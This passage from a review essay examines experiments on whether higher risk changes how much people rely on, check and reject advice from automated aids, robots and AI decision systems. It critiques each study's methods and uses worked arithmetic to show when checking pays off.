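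Ebinger and colleagues' measures can't establish their conclusion that drivers responded appropriately to risk. The researchers recorded how much people relied on the automation, but didn't compare the car's driving with what each person would have done in the same rain. A driver who can't see the road well also drives worse, which is a reason to leave a competent machine in control. None of the slight swerves was dangerous in itself, so in hindsight the drivers didn't need to take over. But they couldn't know that at the time, and watching more closely after a swerve seems sensible either way.

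### Who or what gets hurt

Risk can also vary with what is in danger. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people, most of them in their twenties, to choose between sending a package by automated vehicle and having it transported manually. Each person made 108 decisions, which covered a forklift in a warehouse, a delivery vehicle in a city and a robot carrying a liver through a hospital. A display showed how often the automated vehicle had failed, corresponding to a reliability of 60%, 80% or 100%. The manual option always succeeded.

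The scene on the screen showed what an accident could damage:

| What an accident could damage | Decisions to automate |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle | 64% |
| Someone else's property | 73% |
| Bystanders | 36% |
| Bystanders and property | 42% |

People delegated far less to the machine when it could injure someone. But they delegated more when it could break someone else's property than when it could break only itself, even though the danger was greater. In interviews, participants said they thought property damage hardly mattered and that they often took more risks when it was possible. When bystanders were present, the property made little difference, and participants said the chance of hurting someone overshadowed it.

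Reliance also depended on the vehicle's record. Averaged over all the scenes, participants automated 27% of the deliveries at 60% reliability, 45% at 80% and 89% at 100%. Bystanders lowered reliance much more when the vehicle was known to make mistakes. When it never failed, participants still automated 83% of the deliveries that could hurt bystanders and 80% of those that could hurt both bystanders and property.

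The payoffs complicate the comparison between reliability levels. The researchers alternated the profit from manual delivery between 10% above and 10% below the expected profit from automation, so a person who cared only about expected profit would have automated about half of the deliveries at every level of reliability. Participants seem to have paid more attention to the failure rate. They turned down the perfect vehicle 11% of the time, and arguably they should have done so more often, because in about half of those trials manual delivery was just as safe and paid 10% more. Liehner and colleagues suggest that these refusals show underuse, but that doesn't follow when refusing was often the better decision.

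The experiment's weak point is that the manual option never fails. Only the automated vehicle could injure anyone, so in every trial with bystanders, avoiding it was the safe choice and the right one for anyone who put enough weight on injuries. But human forklift drivers hit people too. We can't conclude much from this result about cases where the machine is dangerous but a person would be more dangerous, and where using the machine less would be a mistake. The participants also weren't paid, so they lost nothing when the imaginary vehicle hit someone.

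The setting had a smaller effect. Participants automated 52% of deliveries in the hospital and 56% in the warehouse, although the odds and the rules were the same. They said in interviews that a small mistake in a hospital could have dramatic consequences. They may have imagined stakes that the experiment did not include.

### A machine against another adviser

In all of these experiments, people could do the job without the machine. In other situations, people must choose between advice from a machine and advice from another person. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, give the example of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane that were on a collision course in 2002. One plane's automated system told its pilot to descend, and he did. The other plane's system told its pilot to climb, but he followed an air traffic controller's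 instruction to descend, and the planes collided.

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) asked 40 participants to choose a route for a military convoy. A human adviser recommended one route, while information from an automated map favoured another. The researchers raised the potential for attack along the routes from low to moderate to high across three scenarios. Participants followed the human less when the risk was higher, although they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on the human and the map. Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023) also found that, under risk, people's stated trust in a decision aid didn't match how much they checked it.

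Lyons and Stokes took this as a sign that people turned towards the automation. The result is often cited as the main exception to the finding that danger lowers reliance, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. The human adviser gave explicit guidance, while the automated map supplied information that people could weigh for themselves. As danger grows, people might sensibly prefer looking at the evidence to taking a recommendation, so the result might reflect the kind of help offered rather than whether it came from a human or a machine. The risk manipulation also changed the routes, so the map may have given people better grounds for rejecting the adviser in the more dangerous scenarios.

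Pearson and colleagues also doubted that the adviser's recommendations had been consistent across scenarios, and they thought 40 participants were too few. In 2016 they used the same software with 126 students, each of whom chose a route once. A map showed past bomb attacks and enemy territory, and it implicitly recommended the safest-looking of three routes. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended another route based on separate information. Neither source recommended the third route.

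This time, students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more. The effect was modest, with students one standard deviation higher on perceived risk about 0.2 standard deviations higher on trust in the officer. Perceived risk didn't predict trust in the map. The students' choices showed no significant preference for either source and didn't vary with perceived risk. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn reach the same result in *In Automation We Trust?* with an extra variable in the analysis, but they appear to use the same sample, so it doesn't count as a replication.

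The two teams measured different things, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded what people did. Pearson and colleagues did not vary the risk, and asked people afterwards how risky the situation had felt and how much they trusted each source. Someone who had just followed the officer along a route with bomb sites on the map might well rate the situation as risky and the officer as trustworthy to make sense of that choice. The researchers also point out that their map wasn't fully automation, because it never did any of the task for the user.

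*Leading the Convoy* compared the same 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers were significantly more likely to choose the route that neither source had recommended. They also reported a lower workload and less risk, though the risk figures are doubtful. *Leading the Convoy* gives 4.52 as the students' average perceived risk, but *In Automation We Trust?* gives the same number for their general willingness to trust others, so one of the papers has probably mixed up its scales.

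The soldiers' choices matter for interpreting Lyons and Stokes. If people can reject both sources, they can rely less on the human without relying more on the machine. Some of the people who stopped following the adviser may have used their own judgment instead.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) came closer to a physical emergency. A robot first guided each participant in an ordinary navigation task, and it guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and filled the area with artificial smoke. Participants then had to decide whether to follow the robot out.

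All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, including those who had just watched it fail. Allowing for the small sample, the share of similar people who would do this is unlikely to be below about 89%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* describes further trials in which some people followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Mistakes by the robot during the emergency itself were the only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following it, and even those didn't stop everyone.

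Robinette's participants followed a robot that had recently got lost, whereas Ebinger's drivers gave up on an automated car in a simulator after slight swerves. But the evacuation experiment can't show that danger made people rely more on the robot, because it had no comparison group that met the robot without smoke and alarms. People might have followed it just as readily without them. The experiment shows only that an apparent emergency didn't make people suspicious enough to reject a robot with a bad record.

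The researchers also considered that the participants may have known they weren't in real danger, in which case the experiment was low-risk despite the smoke. Participants may also have followed the robot because they were young and trusted technology, because they were polite, or because they thought the experiment required it. The last possibility is a serious problem, because volunteers whom a researcher had asked to follow a robot, and who then met the same robot in a smoky corridor, had good reason to think that following it was still the task.

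### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What raised the risk | What people could do instead | Effect on use of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw | A larger loss of their own money | Destroy the enemies themselves | Less use |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Rain, swerves and money | Take the wheel | Less use |
| Liehner and colleagues, bystanders | People the vehicle could hit | Order a manual delivery that never fails | Less use |
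| Liehner and colleagues, property | Goods the vehicle could break | Order a manual delivery that never fails | More use |
| Lyons and Stokes | More potential for attack on the road | Follow a human adviser | Probably more use |
| Robinette and colleagues | Fire alarms and smoke | Find their own way out | Everyone followed the robot, but nobody faced a low-risk version |

Liehner's property trials are the only ones in the table where people clearly used a machine more when more was at risk, and those people said the extra damage hardly mattered to them. When people took the danger seriously, the only evidence of increased use is a drop in reliance on a human and an experiment without a comparison group. The evidence of decreased use is better, though each of those experiments also has a flaw.

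People may use automation less in danger when they have an alternative they feel able to carry out. Shaw's participants could shoot down an enemy themselves, and Ebinger's drivers could take the wheel. In contrast, a student choosing a convoy route knew nothing about the city beyond what the map and the officer provided, and someone in a smoke-filled corridor may have had no better idea of the way out than the robot's. The special operations soldiers fit this explanation well, because they had their own experience to draw on and were more likely to ignore both sources. It would also explain why drivers took over from a swerving car while other people followed a bad robot, since nearly all drivers think they can keep a car in its lane.

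The source of the danger may also matter. Ebinger's car and Liehner's vehicle could cause the harm. In the convoy scenarios and the evacuation, the threat came from attackers or a fire, and the machine offered a way to escape it. Petersen's trust ratings support this explanation, because unreliable warnings lowered trust and fog barely did. Stuck and colleagues' review also supports it, finding that trust falls strongly as people perceive more relational risk, the risk of depending on the machine. Liehner's property trials don't fit, because people used the machine more even though it could do the damage. Shaw's study doesn't fit neatly either, since participants could lose money through their own mistakes as well as the teammate's.

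The existing experiments make it hard to tell these two explanations apart, because most of the people who could do the job themselves were also the people the machine put at risk. The building search could separate them if the soldier used the same robot in two kinds of mission, one where a missed device would kill more people and one where snipers make checking dangerous. If people rely on automation less in any danger when they have an alternative, the soldier should accept fewer unchecked reports in both missions. If they respond to where the danger comes from, she should accept fewer when a missed device would be deadlier and more when there are snipers.

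## Does higher risk help people catch the automation's errors?

Relying less on automation when risk is higher is an improvement only if people reject incorrect advice and still follow correct advice. To test this, researchers must measure how much people check the automation's output, or how often they reject its errors, at both low and high risk. Few experiments do this, and their results conflict. In some, people checked more when the stakes were higher. In one, risk made no difference, and in another, people with more to lose accepted more incorrect advice.

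### Checking at half a metre and at 70 metres

Hoesterey and Onnasch used virtual reality because they wanted participants to feel that a mistake could hurt them, which a story about imaginary casualties rarely achieves. Each participant played the operator of a transmitter on another planet, where clouds of data travelled through a tall transparent mast and sometimes froze. To restart a cloud, the operator rode a capsule to the right height, extended a ramp, walked out along it by physically crossing the laboratory, and reset the cloud with a hand controller. Some clouds froze half a metre above the ground and others at 70 metres.

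Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp unless the operator treated it with the matching alloy. After a wrong choice, the ramp began to crack, and an operator who didn't hurry back to the capsule fell for a second and a half before the scene turned white. The task, the aid and the way operators could fail were the same at both heights, and only the depth of the fall differed.

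The diagnosis depended on four readings, which the operator could open on a control panel. An automated aid helped, in one of two versions:

- 31 people had an aid that gave partial information. It showed whether anything was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic, which narrowed six harmful conditions to three. They had to open at least two readings to work out the rest.
- 34 people had an aid that gave a full diagnosis and showed which liquids to mix. They could follow it without opening any readings, although the researchers had told them always to verify it.

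Hoesterey and Onnasch measured verification as the share of the necessary readings that a participant opened. Participants needed two readings to confirm a harmful condition and four to confirm that all was well. Everyone completed 32 trials, in blocks of four that alternated between the heights. During the trials, they also listened for a voice that called their operator number.

People given the full diagnosis, who could skip the readings, opened fewer of them near the ground than at 70 metres. People given partial information opened about the same share at both heights throughout the session. The interaction between risk and type of aid was only just statistically significant (p was slightly under 0.05).

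People with the full diagnosis checked less than the other group at both heights. The gap between the groups was 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres, about a quarter smaller. Hoesterey and Onnasch had expected the greater danger at 70 metres to eliminate the gap. Decision time followed the same pattern, with a gap of about one standard deviation at half a metre and 0.78 at 70 metres.

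The interaction is partly a product of the task. The partial-information aid forced people to open readings, so their checking could not fall much when the stakes were low. The experiment therefore shows that danger makes people less willing to skip optional checks, which is a narrower finding than danger making people more careful in general.

Hoesterey and Onnasch also excluded three participants who never verified the aid, even at a virtual height of 70 metres. These participants presumably had the full diagnosis, since the other group couldn't do the task without readings. Including them would have reduced the full-diagnosis group's average response to danger by only about 8%, but they were the worst cases of blind reliance in the sample.

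### The feeling of danger fades faster than the checking

Participants rated walking over the ramp as much riskier at 70 metres than near the ground, both on a single question and on a longer questionnaire. Their sense of risk faded between the first block and the last, which psychologists call habituation, and it faded most at 70 metres. The larger drop at 70 metres may be partly an artefact, because ratings near the ground were low from the start and couldn't go much lower.

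*Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* also used virtual heights and found habituation. People felt at greater risk the further they walked out on a virtual plank in mid-air, and fading emotion was linked to growing risk-taking.

In Hoesterey and Onnasch's experiment, height made a growing difference to how much people with the full diagnosis checked, even as the two heights came to feel more alike in danger. These people checked less over the trials, and the decline was much steeper near the ground, where their sense of risk was already low. At 70 metres, their sense of risk fell most, but they mostly kept checking. Hoesterey and Onnasch still infer that danger will lose its effect on checking as operators get used to it, which is plausible over months of routine work.

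People may have responded more to what they stood to lose than to how frightened they were at that moment. The difference in feeling, though it had shrunk, may also still have been large enough to affect behaviour. Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest bringing the same people back for several sessions, which would test their prediction better than 32 trials.

### Was the extra checking appropriate?

The aid was right in every trial. Judged by outcomes alone, the best policy was to follow the full diagnosis every time without opening a reading, so the extra checks at 70 metres were wasted. They lengthened the average trial with the full diagnosis from 38.7 seconds at half a metre to 42.6 seconds at 70 metres, and the share of correct diagnoses was no higher.

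The participants didn't know any of this. The researchers had told them that the aid was very reliable but that they should verify it for their own safety. The fairer question is whether their checking made sense given what they knew, and here it helps to work out how their estimate of the aid should have changed. Each safe crossing was evidence that its diagnosis was right. Suppose an operator starts with no idea how reliable the aid is. By a common rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong after n right ones in a row is

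1 / (n + 2).

The estimated chance that the aid's next diagnosis is wrong is about 17% after 4 right diagnoses and about 3% after 30. Participants who believed the aid was very reliable should have started with a lower estimate, but it should still have fallen.

The benefit of a check is proportional to the chance of an error, so it should have fallen about fivefold over the session. A check is worthwhile only when the loss it prevents outweighs the time it takes, so an operator who wants to save time should stop checking near the ground first and continue longer at 70 metres. The people with the full diagnosis did this, but a nervous operator who never thought about reliability would probably have done the same.

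A test with a perfect aid can't distinguish these two operators, because there are no errors to find. It also can't show whether the extra readings would have caught an error. Someone who opens two readings at 70 metres because she feels she ought to might glance at them and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Hoesterey and Onnasch acknowledge using only perfect aids, and they expect that a failure after many correct diagnoses would sharply reduce trust and increase perceived risk. How well people would notice the failure remains an open question.

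### Paying to check an aid that makes mistakes

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an aid that sometimes made mistakes. Choosing the wrong vehicle lowered their bonus, by more on high-risk missions. They could check the advice with a calculator before deciding, but using the calculator cost them money.

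On high-risk missions, people verified the automation's advice more often, were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, and reported a higher workload. Loft and colleagues argue that the extra checking and workload aren't necessarily a problem, because people caught more errors.

Checking more was a move in the right direction, provided the calculator cost the same on every mission, but it is harder to say whether people checked the right amount. Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) varied the cost of errors and the cost of checking in a counting task with an imperfect aid. Their 32 participants also adjusted in the right direction, relying on the aid less as the cost of errors rose, but overall they tended to rely on it too little. Those aged 65 to 74 adjusted less to the costs than those aged 18 to 28.

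It also matters whether people in Loft's experiment accepted correct advice less often on high-risk missions. Loft and colleagues' main results for risk concern wrong advice, and a rise in correct rejections could happen in two very different ways. In an invented example, an aid is right in 80 missions out of 100, and the calculator always reveals the right answer. At low stakes, when the participant doesn't check, she accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 40% of wrong advice.

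| | Low stakes | High stakes, if she checks more | High stakes, if she only doubts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions checked | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Right advice accepted | 93% | 95% | 86% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct choices out of 100 | 86 | 90 | 83 |

Correct rejections rise from 58% to 70% in both high-stakes columns. If she checks more, she also accepts slightly more of the right advice, and she makes four more correct choices but does 20 more checks. The extra checking is worthwhile if avoiding one wrong choice is worth more than five checks. If she only grows more doubtful about the advice she hasn't checked, she makes three fewer correct choices than before.

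Loft's participants checked more, which makes the better of these two outcomes more likely. They may also have become more doubtful about the advice they didn't check, in which case accuracy would have improved less than the rise in correct rejections suggests.

### What transparency changed

Loft and colleagues also varied the aid's transparency, meaning how much of the reasoning behind its advice people could see. Each participant had either the less or the more transparent version. People with the more transparent version used the calculator less, and only those with the less transparent version took longer on high-risk missions than on low-risk ones. More transparency didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and their workload was about the same.

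Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, since people saved time and checking fees without making worse decisions. That is reasonable if the display gave people some of the information they would otherwise have paid for. But people may instead have stopped checking because seeing the aid's reasoning reassured them. Their accuracy might then have held up only because the display helped them accept right advice more often, which would hide a drop in how often they caught wrong advice.

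Later experiments from the same research programme give some support to this worry. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments that compared less and more transparent aids for choosing uninhabited vehicles. More transparency made people faster and better overall at telling right advice from wrong. But the improvement came from accepting more right advice. People didn't reject significantly more wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. This kind of transparency therefore helps little when the main concern is catching errors.

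### When risk made no difference

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested risk directly and found it had no effect. Their 73 students completed 150 missions, choosing between two vehicles each time. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of these factors changed from mission to mission, and local conditions such as rain changed how the vehicles scored on them. An aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant condition, miscalculated the effect of one, or both.

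A label marked each mission as low or high risk. As in Loft's experiment, a wrong choice on a high-risk mission took more off the bonus, which was worth up to 30 Australian dollars. On 50 of the missions, students could ask for a more transparent display, which was free, unlike the calculator. It included a bar graph of how the Recommender had worked out each score, so a condition that the Recommender had overlooked was missing from the graph. On the other 100 missions, the researchers decided which display the students saw.

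The researchers also made it harder for students to use the shortcut of rejecting advice at the first sign of a mistake. In 10% of the missions where the recommendation was right, the Recommender still made a mistake too small to change the answer, so the shortcut would sometimes have led students to reject correct advice.

Students asked for the more transparent display on 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.10). Risk also had no detectable effect on how often they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, their sensitivity, their bias towards agreeing, or how long they took. Even in the practice missions, where they worked without the Recommender, they did no better when risk was high.

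The experiment was probably large enough to detect a moderate effect. Based on the reported averages, students rejected roughly 70% of the 30 wrong recommendations they each received. If half of the 30 were on high-risk missions, 73 students should have been enough to detect a rise of about six percentage points in the rejection rate, but a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Reading the fuller display took effort, and students had at most 24 seconds to decide. If reading it had taken no effort, they should in theory have asked for it every time, whatever the stakes. Twelve students never asked for it. Those who sometimes asked did so on missions they had already rated as harder, with an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for their other missions.

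A sensible policy would consider both how likely an error is and how serious it would be. The students' requests roughly followed the likelihood of an error, since mistakes are easier to make on missions that seem hard. But the students took little notice of how serious an error would be, although the screen showed the risk label in blue or red.

One explanation is that the students didn't feel much was at stake. The bonus averaged 20 Australian cents a mission over 150 missions. Tatasciore and colleagues can't rule this out, because they asked students how difficult each mission seemed but not how risky. They think it unlikely, since Loft and colleagues had used the same method and found an effect. But Loft's participants could respond to the risk by buying a check on the aid's advice, while the students could only look at more of the aid's working, including its mistakes, and judge for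 themselves whether the recommendation still held.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested the effect of risk only in their first experiment. They dropped the risk labels in the second, which had 88 other students. These students chose the more transparent display on 43% of missions, about as often as in the first experiment.

Tatasciore's team contrast the null result with earlier evidence that people use automation more accurately when more is at stake. Their reference list has three studies of risk: Loft's experiment; Perkins's route-planning study, in which people relied less on the aid when the roads were hazardous; and a conference paper by Satterfield and colleagues that very likely describes the air defence game in Shaw's report. Loft's experiment gives the strongest evidence of the three because its result is specifically about rejecting wrong advice.

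### Trying harder and accepting more wrong advice

Higher stakes can also make reliance worse. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people recruited online to diagnose a made-up bone disease in "X-rays" of cartoon creatures built from blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of a list of symptoms. Everyone judged the same 40 images twice, first alone and then with advice from an AI system, which was wrong on 12 of them. In pilot studies, people hadn't noticed the images were repeated.

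The study varied both the disease scenario and the bonus at stake. In one group's scenario, the disease was mild, and participants could lose part of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the other group's scenario, the disease was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and participants could lose part of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson paid everyone the larger bonus in the end.

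These terms gave the high-stakes group a good reason not to copy the AI. Someone who always followed it would have been 70% accurate. If the bonus shrank linearly, as the announced terms suggest, that person would have kept about two thirds of the small bonus but none of the large one. Participants could also learn how often the AI was wrong, because it made 6 mistakes in a practice round of 20 images and they saw the correct diagnosis each time.

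The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions, so they do seem to have tried harder. But they weren't more accurate, and they gave significantly more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. Johnson also looked at the cases where a person's first answer had differed from the AI's. The figures below are medians:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI when it was right (RAIR) | 61% | 67% |
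| Switched to the AI when it was wrong (100% − RSR) | 58% | 67% |

Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant on its own, although the second comes close (p = 0.054). People with little at stake were barely more likely to switch to right advice than to wrong advice, and people with more at stake were equally likely to do either. If these medians are representative, the extra effort did not help people tell good advice from bad, and it went along with a slightly greater tendency to accept both.

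Johnson concludes that participants under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but the statistical model seems to support a weaker claim. At low stakes, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of sticking to a right answer against wrong advice. High stakes multiplied that odds ratio by 0.32. If the model uses low stakes as its baseline, as its labels imply, thinking longer made almost no difference at high stakes (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1).

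This experiment is small, and its manipulation of stakes may not have worked as intended, since both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5. The high-stakes group also faced a stricter accuracy target as well as a bigger loss. Because people judged each image twice, some of the "switches" may just be inconsistent answers to a hard image, but this problem affects both groups, so it probably can't explain the difference between them.

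### Better judgement or more caution?

No experiment here shows that higher stakes improve discrimination, meaning how accurately people tell right advice from wrong when given the same information. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this most directly by calculating sensitivity and bias at both levels of risk, and neither changed. Johnson's high-stakes group discriminated no better than the low-stakes group. Talone also found no effect of risk in a building search. Hoesterey and Onnasch couldn't measure discrimination because their aid never made a mistake.

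There is better evidence that higher risk makes people look for more information, at least when that information can settle the question. Loft and colleagues gave participants a calculator meant to settle it, and in Hoesterey and Onnasch's experiment two readings were enough to confirm or refute a harmful condition on a planet. In both experiments, people checked more when the stakes were high. The students in Tatasciore's experiment could get only a fuller account of how the aid had reached its answer, and Johnson's participants had only the image and the AI's verdict. Higher risk didn't improve decisions in either of the last two experiments.

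Danger probably makes people try harder, but the effort probably catches errors only when people can use it to check the automation. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Loft's experiment and Ezer's counting task both combined higher stakes with an imperfect aid that people could check, but Ezer's team recorded how often people relied on the aid. Only Loft's result concerns the rejection of wrong advice, so the claim that risk helps people catch errors depends mostly on that result. The experiments also differ in many ways besides whether people could check.

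"More cautious" is a fair summary of the rest, as long as caution can mean more than distrusting the machine. Checking the AI's advice is cautious, but people who can't check it may feel that following it is the cautious choice, particularly if they doubt their own answer. Johnson suggests that pressure may lead people to defer to the AI, partly because deferring lets them share the responsibility for a mistake.

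Designers therefore can't assume that operators in dangerous jobs will make up for an unreliable aid by being more alert. Hoesterey and Onnasch recommend that, where an error could be catastrophic, the aid shouldn't let operators skip verification. Their partial-information aid works this way, since operators must open some readings to finish the diagnosis.

At 70 metres, however, people with the partial-information aid took about 13 seconds longer per trial than those who received a full diagnosis, and overall they got fewer diagnoses right. Hoesterey and Onnasch's full-diagnosis aid made no mistakes, so the comparison could only favour it. If it had erred as often as Tatasciore's Recommender, people who had to work out part of the answer themselves might well have done better than those given a full diagnosis.

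## Does reliability information work differently at high risk?

One way to help operators catch an aid's errors is to tell them in advance where it fails, so that they know which of its answers to check. Talone tested whether this information helps more or less when a mistake would be more serious. Volunteers guarded the perimeter of a search area in virtual reality while a robot looked for target objects inside. The robot was 90% reliable in some environments and 10% reliable in others.

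Talone divided the volunteers into four groups. Two groups received minimal information about the robot's reliability, and two received complete information, including the factors that influenced it. In each pair, one group faced low-risk consequences if the robot missed a target and the other faced high-risk ones.

People with complete information relied on the robot more appropriately, relying on it more where it performed well and less where it performed poorly. The consequences of a mistake didn't affect how appropriate their reliance was. Taken at face value, this means reliability information works about equally well at low and high risk.

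This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the dissertation's abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the information's effect. It also doesn't mention a test of whether that effect changed with risk, or a manipulation check on whether the high-risk groups felt more at risk. If participants didn't much mind the robot missing a virtual object, the experiment compared two low-risk conditions.

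### Why an average isn't enough

The benefit of complete information is easier to trust than the null result for risk, because it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the robot searches 50 bright rooms, where it is right 90% of the time, and 50 dark rooms, where it is right 10% of the time, so its average reliability is 50%. The soldier outside would be right in 70% of rooms of either kind if she judged from the camera feed herself.

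| What she knows | Best policy | Correct answers out of 100 | Looks at the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, 50% | Use her own judgement everywhere | 70 | 100 |
| 90% in bright rooms, 10% in dark ones | Accept the robot's reports in bright rooms, use her own judgement in dark ones | 80 | 50 |

Knowing the conditions gives her ten more correct answers for half the work. If the robot can only report "clear" or "object found", she could do even better by assuming the opposite of whatever it reports in dark rooms, which would give 90 correct answers without looking at all. Real robots are rarely wrong so consistently, though. Talone's 10% may instead be the share of target objects that the robot found in its poor environments. Then a report of "clear" there would mean very little, but an object it reported might well be real.

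The average also hides how much her choices could improve. Say she accepts a share *a* of the robot's reports without knowing which rooms it handles well. Half the reports are right, so she makes the appropriate choice in

0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.5

of cases. She scores 50% whether she accepts every report, none of them or something in between. If Talone's robot spent equal time in good and poor environments, danger could therefore have made the uninformed groups accept far fewer reports without changing how appropriate their reliance was. So the null result for risk doesn't rule out a large change in how much people relied on the robot.

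Not every experiment has found that reliability information helps. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, describe one by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), whose participants did three tasks at once while automation corrected abnormal gauge readings in one of them. Participants were told that the automation's reliability depended on the context and was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". They did no better than people in a previous study who had been told nothing about reliability. Comparing separate studies gives only weak evidence, but the result suggests that busy operators may not use reliability information even when they have it.

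### What the stakes should change

In theory, the value of reliability information depends on the stakes. Suppose again that checking the feed adds 1 to the loss and catches 80% of the robot's errors. The figures below are the expected loss per report, including that 1 for each check, for a soldier who always picks the better of accepting and checking.

| Loss from a wrong report | She knows only the average | She knows the conditions | Value of knowing the conditions |
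|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

The information is useful only at stakes between about 1.4, below which she should check nothing, and 12.5, above which she should check everything.

The result is different if the operator can't check every room. With time for 50 checks, she prevents 36 errors if she spends them all on dark rooms and only 20 if she picks rooms at random. Preventing those 16 extra errors matters more as the stakes rise, so the value of reliability information grows without limit. An operator who must also guard a perimeter is probably closer to this second case, so reliability information should matter most to her on the most dangerous missions.

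Talone's null result is compatible with sensible behaviour. An ideal soldier would have treated the rooms the same way at both risk levels if the consequences at both fell in the middle range, or if she had limited time, even though each choice mattered more at high risk. If the high-risk consequences were severe enough to justify checking every room, a score that rewards relying on the robot where it performs well would have counted some of her sensible checks as mistakes.

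### Which number people hear

People can also misread reliability information. Du and colleagues compared three ways of describing the same detectors' reliability. Their 60 students used a joystick to keep a group of simulated drones level and searched the drones' photo feeds for people, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. A detector warned them when it found a threat. Each student used a poorer and a better detector for 50 trials each, and 30% of the trials contained a threat.

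| What students heard | Figures for the poorer detector | Silent trials left unchecked, poorer detector | Silent trials left unchecked, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is right overall | 74% | 47% | 80% |
| How often its alerts and its silences are right | 54% and 92% | 84% | 91% |
| How many threats it flags, and how many empty scenes it leaves unflagged | 87% and 69% | 38% | 60% |

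The students who were told how often the detector's alerts and silences were right (its predictive values) left the most silent trials unchecked, which gave them more time for the joystick task. They and the group told the overall figure scored higher on the two tasks combined than the group told how many threats the detector flagged. All three groups were about equally accurate at finding threats.

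Du and colleagues explain this by how directly each figure bears on the decision. As with the buzzing robot, an alert was much less likely to be true than the detection rate made it sound. The detector flagged 87% of threats, but its alerts had only a 54% chance of being true. To work out the second figure, the students needed to know how common threats were, and the researchers didn't tell them. Even with that information, many people get the calculation wrong. Manufacturers and test developers often publish the less useful kind of figure. For example, a medical test's accuracy is usually given as the share of sick people it identifies, but a patient with a positive result needs to know the chance that she is sick.

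The experiment had no group that received no information, so it can't show that any of the three descriptions was better than none. It also uses a doubtful standard for what students should have done. When the negative predictive value is 97%, Du and colleagues treat 97% as the optimal rate of reliance, so that an operator should check 3 of every 100 silent scenes. But the operator doesn't know which scenes contain the missed threats, and if she picks 3 at random, she will find 0.09 missed threats on average. She should check either all of the silent scenes or none, depending on how much harm a missed threat would do.

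In Du and colleagues' task, a correct decision about a threat earned at most 5 points. When the poorer detector stayed silent, the chance of a threat was 8%, so checking gained at most 0.4 points on average. The tracking task earned up to 10 points a trial, so the students should have left every silent scene unchecked. If they had lost 50 points for missing a threat, checking would have gained up to 4 points on average, roughly what drone operators lost by looking in Schuler's similar task. At higher stakes than that, the best response to the same 8% chance is to check every time. Du and colleagues kept the payoffs constant, so it isn't known whether their students would have switched to checking.

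### When one drone is bad

The same problem arises when the unreliable part is one machine in a team. In another experiment in Shaw's report, 161 students supervised four drones that labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. Students could accept the label or look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, all four drones were always right, while for the others, one was right only 70% of the time.

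If the drones handle equal numbers of targets, the team with the bad drone is right 92.5% of the time on average, and every error comes from that drone. An operator who knows which drone is bad can catch every mistake by checking a quarter of the labels. But people tend to distrust the whole team, a pattern researchers call system-wide trust. In Shaw's experiment, students who received no information gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often, although three never erred.

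Other students heard each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response. When the team included the bad drone, their trust ratings came closer to each drone's actual reliability. But they were only slightly more accurate than the uninformed students, and Shaw concluded that even perfect knowledge of a system's performance may not be enough to prevent the effect. Because students always received the accuracy figures and feedback together, it isn't clear which improved the ratings.

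Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, also report that when one drone was inaccurate, people with performance information were less accurate, checked more and trusted the perfect drones less. Du and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that information improves performance. Both claims can be true if informed people do better than uninformed ones but worse than people whose drones are all perfect. The setup is so similar to the one in Shaw's report that both may describe the same students, so they should probably count as one result.

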